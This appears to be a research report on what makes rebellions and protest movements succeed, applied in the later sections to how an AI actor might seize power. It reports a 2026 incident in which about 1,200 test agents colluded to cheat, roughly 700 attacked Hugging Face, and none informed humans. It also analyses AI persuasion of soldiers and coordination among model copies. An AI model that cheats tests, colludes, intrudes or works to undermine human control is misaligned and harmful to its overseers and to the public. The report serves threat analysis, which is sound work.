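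The income figure is the most direct evidence on state weakness. If a country's income per person doubled three times, from $1,500 to $12,000, the odds of a rebel victory would fall to about a quarter of what they were. It isn't clear why income has this effect. Fearon and Laitin interpret income as a sign of how well a state can police its territory, while the economists Paul Collier and Anke Hoeffler think people with better-paid work have more to lose by joining a rebellion. The odds against a rich but badly governed state would depend on which explanation is right.

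### Why strong armies lose

Governments have a worse record against insurgents than their nineteenth-century predecessors, despite having far more firepower. Lyall and Wilson's *Rage Against the Machines* (2009) attributes this to mechanisation. Nineteenth-century soldiers often moved on foot and lived off the land, so they had to deal with local people. A mechanised army travels in vehicles and gets its supplies from the rear, so its soldiers learn less about the local population and find it harder to tell insurgents from civilians. They then punish and reward the wrong people, which can drive undecided civilians towards the insurgents.

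Lyall and Wilson tested the argument with their data on 286 insurgencies and with a comparison of two American divisions that served in Iraq in 2003 and 2004. Armies were more likely to lose if they were more mechanised, were foreign occupiers, or fought insurgents who had outside support.

Armies mechanised in the same century that colonial empires collapsed, nationalism spread and superpowers began arming rebels. A regression can adjust for some of these changes but can't easily separate them all. More recent studies of shorter periods give the theory less support. Mehrl (2023), in *Rage and the Machines?*, used new data for 1989 to 2016 and found no relationship between mechanisation and the number of civilians killed. If mechanised armies struggled to identify insurgents, we would expect them to kill more civilians, although greater military power could have offset the effect. Van Wie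 and Jacob Walden compared American and British units in Iraq, and Van Wie argues that an army's structure should always be considered alongside how commanders use it.

The political scientist Ivan Arreguín-Toft emphasizes strategy. His 2001 article *How the Weak Win Wars* covers about 200 wars since 1800 in which one side had at least five times the other's military and population resources. The weaker side won about 12% of these wars in the early nineteenth century and 55% in the late twentieth.

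Arreguín-Toft classes each side's approach as direct if it tries to destroy the enemy's forces, or indirect if it tries to destroy the enemy's will to fight. The weak side won about 24% of the time when both sides used the same approach and about 63% of the time when their approaches differed. He argues that a mismatch lets the weak side avoid the kind of fighting in which its opponent's resources count most, and that strong states often lose patience in the long war that follows.

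The 63% figure is based on only roughly 25 wars. The weak side won about 29% of all the wars, which implies that the two sides' approaches differed in only about one in eight. Weak sides also don't choose a strategy at random. Guerrilla warfare needs refuges and civilian support, and a group that has both would have better odds whatever strategy it chose. The record probably also overstates how well guerrilla warfare works, because it omits groups that collapsed early.

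### Rebels who use terrorism

Fortna's *Do Terrorists Win?* (2015) tests whether terrorism helps rebels in civil wars. Earlier studies of terrorist groups often didn't compare them with similar groups that avoided terrorism. The sample is 104 rebel groups in large civil wars since 1989, according to Hot Air's summary of the study, *Does terrorism work?* (2015). Fortna counts a group as terrorist if it used systematic, indiscriminate violence against civilians, and ranks outcomes from total defeat to outright victory.

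Rebels who used terrorism were less likely to achieve their political aims, though their wars lasted longer. Defense One's *How Terrorism Prolongs Conflict But Loses the War* (2015) reports Fortna's conclusion that the disadvantages of terrorism generally outweigh the advantages. Terrorism takes few resources and its users are hard to eliminate, but it doesn't help them take or hold territory.

Fearon and Laitin's model can reproduce both findings. Suppose terrorism lowered the rebels' yearly chance of winning from 4% to 2% and the government's from 8% to 6%. The expected length of the war would rise from about 8 years to 12.5, and the rebels' chance of eventual victory would fall from 33% to 25%.

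Losing may instead cause terrorism. *Twisting Arms and Sending Messages*, a study of terrorist tactics in civil wars, describes them as useful for coercing a much stronger government, which would probably win anyway. Rebels may also attack civilians after battlefield defeats to rally their supporters. To address this problem, Fortna first examines which rebels use terrorism, then controls for factors that could affect both that choice and the war's outcome. Her data build on those of Cunningham and his colleagues, which include ratings of rebel strength.

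Statistical controls for a group's strength can account for weakness that researchers have measured, but not for a group's private knowledge that it is about to lose. The controls will also be biased if knowing how a conflict ended influenced the strength ratings. The evidence is good enough to reject the claim that terrorism usually works, but it gives weaker support to the claim that a given group would have achieved more by avoiding terrorism.

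### Predicting cases that researchers did not use

A factor can fit past wars well and still predict new ones poorly, especially when researchers choose among many possible factors. Rubin and Malone's AUC of 0.921 is the only result here from cases held out when fitting the model. That score is very good, but it measures how well the model predicts which groups reach civil war, and there appears to be no comparable test for which groups win.

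A model with an AUC of 0.921 still makes many errors. It might flag 84% of the groups that go on to civil war and wrongly flag 16% of the rest. If 20 of every 100 groups escalate, it would flag about 17 of them, along with about 13 of the other 80.

Victory is rarer, so it would be harder to predict. Suppose that 4 of every 100 new groups eventually win. An equally accurate model of victory would identify about 19 of the 100 as likely winners, but only 3 or 4 of them would win. Each group on that list would have about an 18% chance of winning, more than four times the average.

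A forecaster would probably do worse than this. Rubin and Malone's test cases come from the same years as the cases they used to fit the model, 1970 to 2012, so the test doesn't show how well the model would work on later conflicts. A forecaster also has to rate a group's strength before its major battles and guess whether a foreign sponsor will stay. In mid-2021, for example, predicting when Kabul would fall depended largely on predicting how long Afghan government forces would keep fighting without American support.

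## Participation, defection and organisation as causes of success

Larger campaigns win more often, and nonviolent campaigns rarely fail once the security forces desert the government in large numbers. But civilians and soldiers also abandon a government because they think it is about to fall, so neither pattern is good evidence that participation or defection causes success. Among armed rebels, ideology and discipline seem to make wars longer and bloodier without making victory more likely.

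### How size might lead to success

Chenoweth and Stephan attribute the success of nonviolent campaigns mainly to what they call the participation advantage. In *The Success of Nonviolent Resistance Campaigns*, the first chapter of their 2011 book, they argue that people face lower moral, physical, informational and commitment barriers to joining a nonviolent campaign than an insurgency. A guerrilla has to be willing to kill, fit enough to fight, able to find a secret organisation and ready to leave home, whereas almost anyone can join a march after work. Nonviolent campaigns attract about four times as many people as violent ones, according to The New Arab's *Why are anti-Trump protesters talking about 'the 3.5 percent rule'?*.

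Chenoweth and Stephan think size helps a campaign in several ways. A large campaign can do more economic damage through strikes and boycotts, and it can survive more arrests. A government that attacks a large unarmed crowd risks angering people who had stayed at home. Soldiers and officials are also more likely to have friends or relatives in a large campaign, which makes them less willing to follow orders.

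All of this seems to have happened in the Philippines in 1986. After Ferdinand Marcos claimed to have won an election, his opponents held a general strike, boycotted businesses owned by his associates and withdrew their money from state-controlled banks. When part of the army rebelled, civilians surrounded the barracks and stood between the rebels and the troops still loyal to Marcos. A communist insurgency had fought the same government for years without taking power. But the United States signalled its support for the opposition and flew Marcos out of the country, so we can't tell from this case how much the crowds achieved by themselves.

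The evidence that repression backfires is mixed. In their 2008 article, Chenoweth and Stephan found that among campaigns that governments met with violence, the odds of full success rather than failure were about six times higher for nonviolent campaigns than for violent ones. But they found no significant effect of government violence on nonviolent campaigns' chances of success, though they had expected it to improve them. Repression therefore seems to harm nonviolent campaigns less than violent ones, but these results don't show that it helps them.

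### What the defection estimates show

In their 2008 article, Chenoweth and Stephan estimated that security force defections multiplied the odds of success rather than failure by about 46 among 94 nonviolent campaigns. Among 173 violent campaigns, they estimated a multiple of about two, which was not statistically significant. They counted only large-scale breakdowns in the security forces' execution of orders as defections, not individual desertions.

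The 46 probably depends on a very small number of cases. About half of the 94 nonviolent campaigns succeeded, and 52% of the successes involved defections, which gives roughly 26 successes with defections and 24 without. About a quarter of nonviolent campaigns failed completely, or roughly 24 of the 94. Ignoring the other variables in the model, the multiple would depend as follows on how many of those failures involved defections:

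| Failed campaigns with defections | Odds of success multiplied by |
|---|---|
| 1 of 24 | 25 |
| 2 of 24 | 12 |
| 3 of 24 | 8 |
| 4 of 24 | 5 |

A multiple near 46 is therefore possible only if almost no failed campaign had large defections. A few more such failures, or a few different coding decisions, would make the multiple much smaller, though the effect would still be large. Datasets also tend to miss failed campaigns. Chenoweth and Stephan's 2011 book instead reports that defections raise the probability of success by 60%.

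The timing of defections is a more serious problem. The data include defections at any point up to the end of a campaign, so a general who changed sides on the dictator's last day in power counts the same as one who did so months earlier. Chenoweth and Stephan acknowledge that they can't establish causation without tracking the order of events.

They also found no clear evidence that nonviolence makes soldiers more likely to defect, although this is an important step in their argument. Their estimate implies that nonviolence multiplies the odds of a major defection by 1.5, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.9 to 2.6. With the model's other variables set to zero, this raises the chance of a major defection from about 19% to 26%. An effect of that size may well be real, but it would be far too small to explain why nonviolent campaigns succeed twice as often as violent ones.

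Nearly half of the successful nonviolent campaigns, including many of the 1989 revolutions in Eastern Europe, won without large defections by the security forces. Chenoweth and Stephan suggest that civilians and bureaucrats may have withdrawn their support instead, which their measure of defection would not capture. In Sudan in 2019, for example, professional associations stopped cooperating with the government, and in South Africa many white business owners turned against apartheid after strikes, boycotts and sanctions.

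### The 3.5% rule

The 3.5% rule, which Chenoweth first presented in a 2013 TEDx talk, originally stated that no campaign has failed after 3.5% of the population took part in a peak event. It builds on a 1995 book by the political scientist Mark Lichbach, who had proposed a similar 5% rule. According to the Commons Library, an online library for activists, Chenoweth counted the people at a single event, usually the largest demonstration, and left out those who took part only on other days. For armed campaigns, the count was usually the maximum number of fighters.

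Crowd sizes are hard to estimate, so it can be unclear whether a campaign mobilised 3.5% of the population. Transcend Media Service's *The ‘3.5% Rule’* lists the Philippine uprising, Estonia's Singing Revolution and Georgia's Rose Revolution as campaigns that did. The largest rally in the Philippines drew about 2 million people from a population of roughly 55 million, or 3.6%. If the crowd estimate were 10% too high, the true share would be 3.3%, below the threshold.

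Chenoweth's *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule* (2020) calls the rule a tendency rather than a law. Most successful nonviolent campaigns never mobilised 3.5% of the population. Ukraine's Orange Revolution drew about a million people to central Kyiv, roughly 2% of the country's population. Chenoweth also warns that the rule describes campaigns whose organisers had never heard of it, so nobody knows whether it would hold for a movement that aimed for 3.5% without first building the organisation and wider support that earlier movements had.

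Popular summaries often get the 3.5% rule wrong. Harvard Kennedy School, where Chenoweth works, has said that most successful movements reached the threshold, but Chenoweth reports that most did not. The Center for American Progress, a US think tank, cites more than 300 cases of transformative change in which 3.5% of the population or less took part. But the original dataset had only 323 campaigns, and about two-thirds of them did not fully succeed.

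Two campaigns are known to have failed after passing the threshold. One was the armed revolt in Brunei in 1962, which British troops put down. The other was the uprising that began in Bahrain in 2011, where more than 6% of the population took part at the peak. Yom and Gause (2012) judge that a revolution nearly succeeded there in March 2011, the month Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates sent forces to help the monarchy.

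The failures in Bahrain and Brunei fit the idea that size helps a movement mainly by causing defections. Most of Bahrain's protesters were Shia Muslims, while the monarchy had filled its security forces mainly with Sunnis, many of them recruited abroad. Few of its soldiers therefore had relatives in the crowd. Both rulers could also call on foreign troops with even fewer local ties. Two cases can't prove this explanation, but they suggest that a crowd's size matters less when soldiers have no connection to it.

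Even if 20 campaigns had passed the 3.5% threshold and all had succeeded, the true failure rate above it could still be as high as 14% at 95% confidence. The rule also has the same timing problem as the defection estimates, because the largest crowd often gathers when a government is visibly collapsing and protest has become safe. In those cases, the campaign is large because it is about to succeed.

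### Why campaigns have become smaller and less successful

In the 1980s, the average nonviolent campaign involved about 2% of the population at its peak, according to Chenoweth. That figure rose to 2.7% in the 1990s but has been only 1.3% since 2010. The success rate roughly halved between the 1990s and the 2010s, and Chenoweth sees smaller movements as a major reason for the decline.

The match is suggestive, but it comes from three or four decades of averages, and many other things changed over the same period, including reporting. Chenoweth notes that the internet has made it easier to learn about events that would previously have gone unreported. If researchers now find small, short campaigns that they would have missed in the 1980s, average size and the success rate would both fall even if the campaigns themselves had not changed. Better coverage could also explain some of the recent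 increase in new campaigns.

Chenoweth's other explanations involving the movements probably account for less of the decline. The share of nonviolent campaigns with a violent fringe rose from 30–35% before 2010 to more than half afterwards. Even if a violent fringe cut a campaign's chance of success from 50% to 25%, a rise in the share of such campaigns from 33% to 55% would lower the overall success rate by only about 5 or 6 percentage points, while the actual fall was about 30. The effect is probably smaller still, because Chenoweth has found that organised armed violence seems to hurt nonviolent campaigns but that unarmed violence, such as rioting, has a more ambiguous effect.

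Digital organising may have done more damage. Social media lets people assemble a crowd within days, before they have an organisation that can plan, negotiate or keep a strike going. It also makes protesters easier to identify, but this is a problem only because governments have learned to exploit it, so the explanation is partly about governments.

Participation also depends on what governments do. A government that infiltrates a movement, arrests its organisers and frightens its supporters will face smaller crowds. If these tactics have become more common, falling participation is the means by which government learning has made movements less successful, not a rival explanation for the decline. Chenoweth accepts that governments may have learned in this way, but is more sceptical that entrenched regimes or weaker American pressure explain the decline. Observers tend to call a regime entrenched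 until it falls and weak afterwards, as they did with Omar al-Bashir's government in Sudan. American support for democracy was also never very consistent.

Beissinger puts more weight on what governments have learned. In an interview on the Democracy Paradox podcast, he says that some rulers now wait for protesters to tire, as he thinks Belarus's government did, and move in once the crowds have shrunk. He also says that digital technology mostly disrupted governments until about 2015 and has since helped them identify dissenters. That shift can't explain the start of the decline, because participation and success rates were already falling in the 2000s.

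The success rate of violent campaigns has fallen even more steeply than that of nonviolent ones, which also counts against an explanation that looks only at protest movements. Overreliance on demonstrations is unlikely to explain why insurgents fail more often. Insurgents lost much of their foreign support after the Cold War, which may be enough to explain their decline. But stronger or better-informed governments would hurt both kinds of campaign, and that possibility deserves more weight than Chenoweth gives it.

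### Thresholds and the difficulty of prediction

Even a good estimate of how many people oppose a government may not show how many will join a revolt. In 1978, the sociologist Mark Granovetter described a simple model to explain this. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must already be taking part before they will join.

Suppose that 100 people will each join a revolt once a certain number of others have joined, and that these thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with a threshold of 0 starts alone, the person with a threshold of 1 joins, and so on until all 100 are taking part. If the second person's threshold were 2 instead of 1, the first person would still act, but nobody would join them and the revolt would end there. That change raises the average threshold only from 49.50 to 49.51, which is too small a difference for an opinion poll to detect.

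Around 1990, the economist Timur Kuran applied this idea to revolutions. He argued that people living under a repressive government often pretend to support it, so nobody knows how many would turn against it if others did so first. Even the opposition can't tell how close it is to winning. This would explain why the Iranian revolution of 1979 and the collapse of communism in Eastern Europe ten years later surprised almost everyone, although both seemed inevitable soon afterwards.

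Granovetter's example is unusually fragile, because the revolt needs exactly one person at every step. A more realistic version draws each of the 100 thresholds at random. The results then depend heavily on how cautious people are in general:

| Range of thresholds | Chance that nobody acts | Chance that everyone joins |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 99 | 37% | 3% |
| 0 to 49 | 13% | 80% |
| 0 to 24 | 2% | 98% |

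A revolt that everyone joins is possible but very unlikely in the first row, and almost certain in the last. Individual quirks matter most in the rows between, where two countries with the same level of discontent can easily have opposite outcomes. Under this model, someone who knew roughly how willing people were to protest could still estimate the odds of a revolt, though not the outcome of a particular case. A base rate is useful in the same way, since it averages over many countries whose thresholds nobody could observe.

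It is very hard to know which row a country is in. People's thresholds also change, for example when the police kill a protester or food prices rise. Because researchers can't measure thresholds before a revolt, they can fit the model to almost any outcome afterwards, which makes it hard to test.

The model may also apply to soldiers. An officer who mutinies alone will probably face a court martial, but one who mutinies after most of the army has done so is fairly safe. Defections would then tend to stay very small or spread until the government fell. That would help explain why so few failed campaigns involve large defections. It would also mean that the estimated multiple of 46 partly measures the government's collapse rather than an earlier cause of it.

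### Revolt near the centre of power

Where people revolt matters as well as how many take part. Beissinger describes a trade-off he calls the proximity dilemma. Revolutionaries ultimately need to control the capital, and a revolt there can paralyse the administration and the economy. But the government's police and soldiers are also concentrated there, so revolts are easiest to crush where they do the most damage.

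For most of the twentieth century, armed revolt in cities was unlikely to succeed. Beissinger estimates that only about one in five armed urban revolutions did. Rural rebels were safer, but the Chinese Communists took about 21 years to win from the countryside, and life in a capital can go on almost normally throughout a rural war.

Distance also gives rebels time to recover from mistakes. Castro returned to Cuba in 1956 in a leaking boat and had to land about 15 kilometres from the planned site. One of his men was an informer, and government forces soon attacked and killed or scattered most of the group. Che Guevara then led survivors in the wrong direction because he had misidentified the North Star. They still reached the mountains and won two years later. An urban uprising usually lasts days or weeks, so its leaders get few chances to correct such mistakes, although the government also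 has to decide quickly.

Urban growth changed the trade-off by letting revolutionaries use large crowds instead of weapons. About nine cities had more than a million people in the early twentieth century, and 516 do now. The average share of a country's population living in its capital has risen from about 7% in 1900 to 19%. The army can still shoot into a very large unarmed crowd, but a government that does this in the middle of the capital risks a backlash that a massacre in a remote village would not produce.

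Beissinger finds that urban civic revolutions are more likely to succeed the closer protesters get to the chief executive's office. He thinks this matters more than the share of the population that takes part. Protests spread across a country could therefore put less pressure on its leader than a smaller crowd outside the presidential palace. The American "No Kings" protests of 14 June 2025, for example, drew between 2 million and 4.8 million people, or about 0.6% to 1.4% of the population, but they were spread across more than 2,150 demonstrations.

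It is hard to tell how much of this effect comes from location. Protesters get close to a president's office when the police can't or won't stop them, so proximity may partly be a sign that the government is already losing control. Governments at least behave as if location matters. Bahrain's rulers demolished the Pearl Monument, where the 2011 protesters had gathered, and Russian authorities directed opposition rallies to sites far from central Moscow. Myanmar's generals moved the capital to a site where a popular revolt was less likely.

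Beissinger says that between 7% and 18% of the population took part in successful revolutions, several times Chenoweth's averages. His figures are probably higher because he counts everyone who took part at any stage, whereas Chenoweth counts the crowd at one event. Comparing a new movement with past ones requires the same measure for both. A movement that involved 7% of the population over several months might have had only 2% on the streets on its biggest day.

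Beissinger agrees that these revolutions depend on defections from the elite. He finds that hybrid regimes, which combine elections with dictatorship, are the most vulnerable. In Serbia and to some extent in Ukraine, opposition leaders had made contact with people inside the regime before the revolution began. Such contacts could be an important cause of success that measures of crowd size don't capture. They could also be a sign that the regime had already started to divide and insiders were looking for a way out.

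### Ideology and organisation in armed groups

Armed rebels can't rely on crowds of that size, so their organisation and commitment might matter more. Balcells and Kalyvas (2025), in *Ideology and Revolution in Civil Wars*, tested this with the revolutionary socialist groups of the Cold War. They followed some version of Marxism and wanted to build a one-party state with a centrally planned economy. Examples include the FARC and the ELN in Colombia, the Naxalites in India and the Shining Path in Peru.

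Balcells and Kalyvas expected such groups to fight well for two reasons. First, they were armies run by parties, and many units had a political commissar as well as a military commander. Second, they worked closely with civilians. They recruited through front organisations, trained health workers, taught people to read and, in some cases, used violence selectively. Foreign aid helped some of these groups, but others received little or none, and Balcells and Kalyvas conclude that aid alone can't explain the results.

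Wars involving revolutionary socialists were more often guerrilla wars, lasted longer and killed more people in battle than other civil wars, but the socialist rebels were no more likely to win than other rebels. Balcells and Kalyvas call this the Marxist paradox. They suggest that governments and their supporters fought these groups much harder than they would have fought less ambitious rebels, because the groups threatened to destroy the existing order.

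In Fearon and Laitin's model, a rebel group could fight better without winning more often. Good organisation might make the rebels harder to destroy and halve the government's yearly chance of winning. If the government's stronger response also halves the rebels' yearly chance, the rebels' odds of eventual victory don't change, but the war lasts twice as long on average.

Another possible explanation is that revolutionary socialists tended to fight relatively strong states, some of which may have been strong before the war rather than made strong by it. In that case, ideology could have improved the rebels' chances while their choice of opponent reduced them. A war's length and death toll are also imperfect measures of how well rebels fight, since the dead include their own soldiers.

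Other research on ideology mostly measures cohesion and survival rather than victory. Ugarriza and Craig, cited by Balcells and Kalyvas, found that Colombian rebel groups became more cohesive when they invested in indoctrination. Toft and Zhukov found that Islamist groups in the Caucasus were more resilient than nationalist ones. In Fearon and Laitin's terms, these results suggest that ideology lowers the government's chance of winning, but they don't show that it raises the rebels' chance.

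Shared ideology may also reduce fighting between rebel groups. Balcells, Chen and Pischedda found that pairs of competing revolutionary socialist groups were more likely to form alliances than any other kind of pair, including groups that drew on the same ethnic community. But such groups were also notorious for splitting over doctrine.

A split can be disastrous for a rebel group, but it can also produce a stronger one. In 2004, the eastern commander of the Tamil Tigers, a separatist group in Sri Lanka, broke away with several thousand fighters and later sided with the government. The army took control of the east in 2007 and destroyed the rest of the group in 2009. The Eritrean People's Liberation Front, by contrast, grew out of factions that had left an older rebel group in the early 1970s. It fought the older group, drove it out of Eritrea by 1981 and defeated the Ethiopian army in 1991.

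Those cases show why the average effect of splits is hard to estimate. Groups often divide because they are already losing, or because the government has offered one faction a deal, so a poor record after a split doesn't prove that the split caused the defeat. Successful breakaway groups create the opposite error. A dataset that lists each organisation separately would record the Eritrean People's Liberation Front as a winner and the group it left as a loser, even though many people had fought in both.

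## Which causes of success an AI actor could supply and which it would lack

An AI actor could add and coordinate members much more easily than human rebels can, and recent experiments suggest that it could also win arguments with strangers. But it would start without soldiers, territory or a population that sees it as one of their own. Its access to money, weapons and foreign backing is harder to judge because most claims about it are forecasts.

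| Factor | What helped human rebels | Evidence on AI | Still conjecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | Larger campaigns and larger armed groups won more often | A company can run tens of thousands of agents at once | Whether copies would impress soldiers and officials as a crowd does |
| Coordination | Discipline kept groups fighting longer, without clearly helping them win | Hundreds of agents worked together for days | Whether copies would stay united for years, or once their aims conflicted |
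| Persuasion | Relatives, recruiters and organisers brought people in | AI beat expert persuaders in text conversations | Whether it could get people to risk their lives |
| Money | Foreign aid and illegal trades paid for fighters | AI raised small donations for a charity | Large sums that an AI actor could keep and spend |
| Military force | Rebels who matched the army were far more likely to win | Agents broke into a company's computers | Control of weapons or robots |
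| Territory | Remote bases prolonged wars | None | Computers that no government could reach |
| Outside sponsors | Changes in foreign support often preceded victory | None | A state backing an AI actor against a rival |
| Defections | Nonviolent campaigns rarely failed after large defections | None involving soldiers or officials | Mutinies that an AI actor brought about |
| Legitimacy | A popular cause and trusted leaders | Labelling messages as AI-written has not made them less persuasive | Whether people would obey an AI actor or its human front |
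| Survival after failure | Amnesties, exile and remote terrain allowed second attempts | New agents repeated earlier misconduct after their operator had erased its traces | Copies that their operators could not shut down |

Most of the evidence on AI comes from an investigation of one incident in July 2026 and from a set of experiments on persuasion.

### What 1,200 agents did together

Rebels have to find each recruit, persuade them to join and trust them not to inform on the group. An AI actor could add a member by starting another copy of itself, which takes computing power but no persuasion.

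The July 2026 incident is the best evidence of how copies behave once they can communicate. To test their hacking skills, OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, AI systems that use software tools to work through a task by themselves. It meant to keep them apart, and it had unintentionally given many of them impossible tasks. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages and used it to look for ways to cheat. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mostly hoping to learn how the test was scored. Around 95% of the attackers were copies of one internal OpenAI model, and nearly all the rest were copies of another, GPT-5.6 Sol.

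The participation rate depends on which group it is measured against, as it does for human revolts. The 700 were 58% of the agents that used the message board. Of the 533 that were active on the board while the attack was growing, more than 90% joined. But the participants were at most a few per cent of all the agents OpenAI launched, most of which presumably never found the board. The 90% rate therefore applies to a group that had mostly gone looking for a way to cheat and then found others doing the same.

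Several findings suggest strong agreement among the agents. They shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks, and agents about to run out of time passed their work on to others. Some ran experiments that were likely to make their own task fail. Under pressure from others, one gave up a run that still had a large budget.

The agents also didn't inform on each other. Wijk and colleagues searched about 1,300 transcripts and found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did. Human conspiracies leak much more often. In Uganda, most new rebel groups collapsed soon after the government found out about them. An AI actor whose copies never informed on each other would have a large advantage over those groups. But the agents in the transcripts had no obvious way to report what they saw, and OpenAI had trained them to collaborate with other agents in some settings.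 Agents with a reporting channel and training to use it might behave very differently.

Other findings suggest that the agents were less united than the numbers imply. They ignored each other's requests to wait, overwrote shared work and argued about it. One agent accidentally impersonated another. One judged the attack malicious and stayed out of it, and another vetoed a plan to contact an outsider because it thought this was unethical. Even near-identical copies needed managers, and one agent sent about 10% of all assignments on the board during its active periods.

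The agents' reasons for joining also look more like shared interest than loyalty. Among 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, 97 wanted information about how the test was scored, and only 21 mentioned helping their peers. Many of those that sacrificed their own runs had already concluded they would fail, so they gave up very little. Agents with the same impossible task have a reason to cooperate, but that reason would disappear if one copy could gain at another's expense.

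The investigation has serious limits. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which set the scope of their work and could redact their report. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to read most of the material. They found errors in its analysis and warn that it may have exaggerated how well the agents coordinated. The agents were trying to pass a test, and the investigation covered less than a week of their activity. Rebel coalitions often hold together during the fighting and then break apart over who will govern, which these agents never had to decide.

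### What copies share

Copies of a model share the same weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model responds, so they tend to reach the same conclusions without discussing them. In the July incident, agents set up two separate message boards within hours of each other, and the agent that created the larger one didn't know about the other.

Copies of a model don't necessarily share the same aims. Companies often give them different further training, and a copy's instructions and experience also shape what it does. Even copies with the same aim can be rivals, for example if each wants to be the one that keeps running.

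How alike copies of a model think matters a great deal when a plan needs everyone to cooperate. Suppose a seizure of power requires the cooperation of ten people or machines in key positions, and copies of the same model always make the same choice.

| Chance that any one cooperates | Ten people deciding independently | Ten machines running three unrelated models | Ten copies of one model |
|---|---|---|---|
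| 80% | 11% | 51% | 80% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 13% | 50% |
| 20% | Almost zero | 0.8% | 20% |

A plot among ten people usually fails because one of them refuses, whereas ten copies of one model effectively make a single decision. The table exaggerates this difference, because people influence each other and copies don't always agree, as the agent that refused to join the attack shows. But applying the human odds to a group of copies could still give a badly wrong estimate.

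Copies also share their mistakes. Within hours, the agents in the July incident had found a way to work out the test's answers. But from reading a paper about the test, they assumed that OpenAI would disqualify answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI was running no such check, so they could have submitted the answers and received full marks. Instead, hundreds of agents spent days on an obstacle that didn't exist. When Che Guevara misidentified the North Star in 1956, he misled only the men with him, whereas a mistake shared by every copy would mislead the whole army.

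A shared weakness also helps the defender, because an operator that finds a reliable sign of misconduct in one copy of an AI can look for it in all the others. Governments fighting rebels mostly lack this advantage, since learning to recognise one rebel teaches them little about the next.

The biggest difference from a human movement may be that copies of an AI stop when their computers do, whereas guerrillas can keep fighting for weeks without pay or supplies. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the message board stopped at the same moment, including those coordinating the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably ended their runs. Activity against the company dropped sharply, and it locked out the remaining agents the next day. The attack had also stopped producing useful results, so the shutdown probably wasn't the only cause of the decline.

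### Persuading a stranger and persuading a soldier

To win without its own army, an AI actor would need people to act for it and, above all, soldiers to stop obeying the government. The best evidence on AI persuasion is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments in which people exchanged text messages with either an AI system or a human persuader, without knowing which. In three of them, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that typically lasted about 14 minutes.

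| Human persuaders | Average shift they achieved | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

The debaters had helped to choose the topics, spent about eight hours preparing and could win cash prizes. Of the people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human.

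The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI system or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. The AI system increased the average donation by 21p compared with an unrelated chat, and the canvassers increased it by 7p.

AI's lead over human debaters in persuading people seems to come from how much information it can supply. It answered almost instantly with an average of 294 words, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues made AI write at human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The number of factual claims in a conversation also predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims.

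The stakes in these experiments were much lower than in a mutiny. Participants risked nothing by changing their rating of a policy, and nobody in the fourth experiment could lose more than £1, whereas a soldier who refuses an order may go to prison or be shot. Donating is still closer to disobedience than agreeing is, because it requires people to act and give something up.

The participants were also paid volunteers who had agreed to read what a stranger wrote. Soldiers live with officers and comrades whom they know and trust and who can argue back, and an army can restrict soldiers' phones. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that AI's lead over strangers in persuasion may not extend to persuaders whom people already know and trust.

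Persuasion also has to last until the order comes. When researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, the researchers could no longer detect an effect on giving.

The best case for taking AI persuasion seriously is that small effects could matter if they reached many soldiers at once. In Granovetter's threshold model, each person joins a revolt once the number of others who have joined reaches that person's threshold. If 100 soldiers have random thresholds between 0 and 99, the chance that all of them mutiny is about 3%. Lowering the top of the range by a fifth, to 79, raises the chance to about 39%. An AI actor could therefore achieve more by making every soldier slightly more willing to disobey than by completely converting a handful.

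There appears to be no evidence on whether AI can lower thresholds of this kind. If the effect faded as quickly as the participants' change of opinion did, most of it would disappear within months. Governments could also use AI to keep soldiers loyal, and they have much better access to soldiers. An AI adviser that officers had consulted for years would be a harder case, because it would already be familiar to them. The existing experiments give far more support to the idea that AI could attract sympathisers and raise money than to the idea that it could split an army.

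### Money, weapons and territory

An AI actor that copies itself gains labour, but copying alone doesn't give it weapons. Human rebels have often relied on foreign governments for weapons and money, and some have raised their own funds, as the FARC did from the cocaine trade.

The donation experiment suggests that AI could raise money too, but only in small amounts. At 21p per conversation, a million conversations would raise about £210,000, and that assumes people would give their own money to a rebellion as readily as they gave a bonus to a famous charity. AI systems could probably earn much more by working, but their earnings normally go to whoever operates them. An AI actor would need a person or company to hold its money, and that partner could keep it, report it or have the account frozen.

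An AI actor's lack of military force is a bigger gap, because rebels who could match the army were much more likely to win. The Hugging Face attack shows that agents can break into a technology company's systems within days, a serious capability that past guerrillas lacked. But access to a company's data doesn't give an AI actor command of troops, and soldiers can still use their rifles when their computers fail. If an AI actor did enough damage to frighten a government, the government might shut down many more computers than it otherwise would.

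Holding territory helped human rebels survive, though it had no clear effect on whether they won. The closest equivalent for an AI actor would be a supply of computers that its opponents couldn't reach. Large datacentres are hard to hide because they stay in one place, use a great deal of electricity and need a steady supply of replacement parts. An AI actor couldn't move one to safety the way Castro's survivors retreated into the mountains in 1956. Copies of the AI can move between computers, which gives it a kind of mobility that rebels never had, but each copy still has to run on somebody's machine.

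### Sponsors, legitimacy and second attempts

A foreign state could make up for many of these shortages by supplying an AI actor with computers, money or weapons. Human groups with foreign sponsors escalated to civil war far more often than groups without them, though partly because sponsors choose promising groups. There is no comparable evidence about AI actors.

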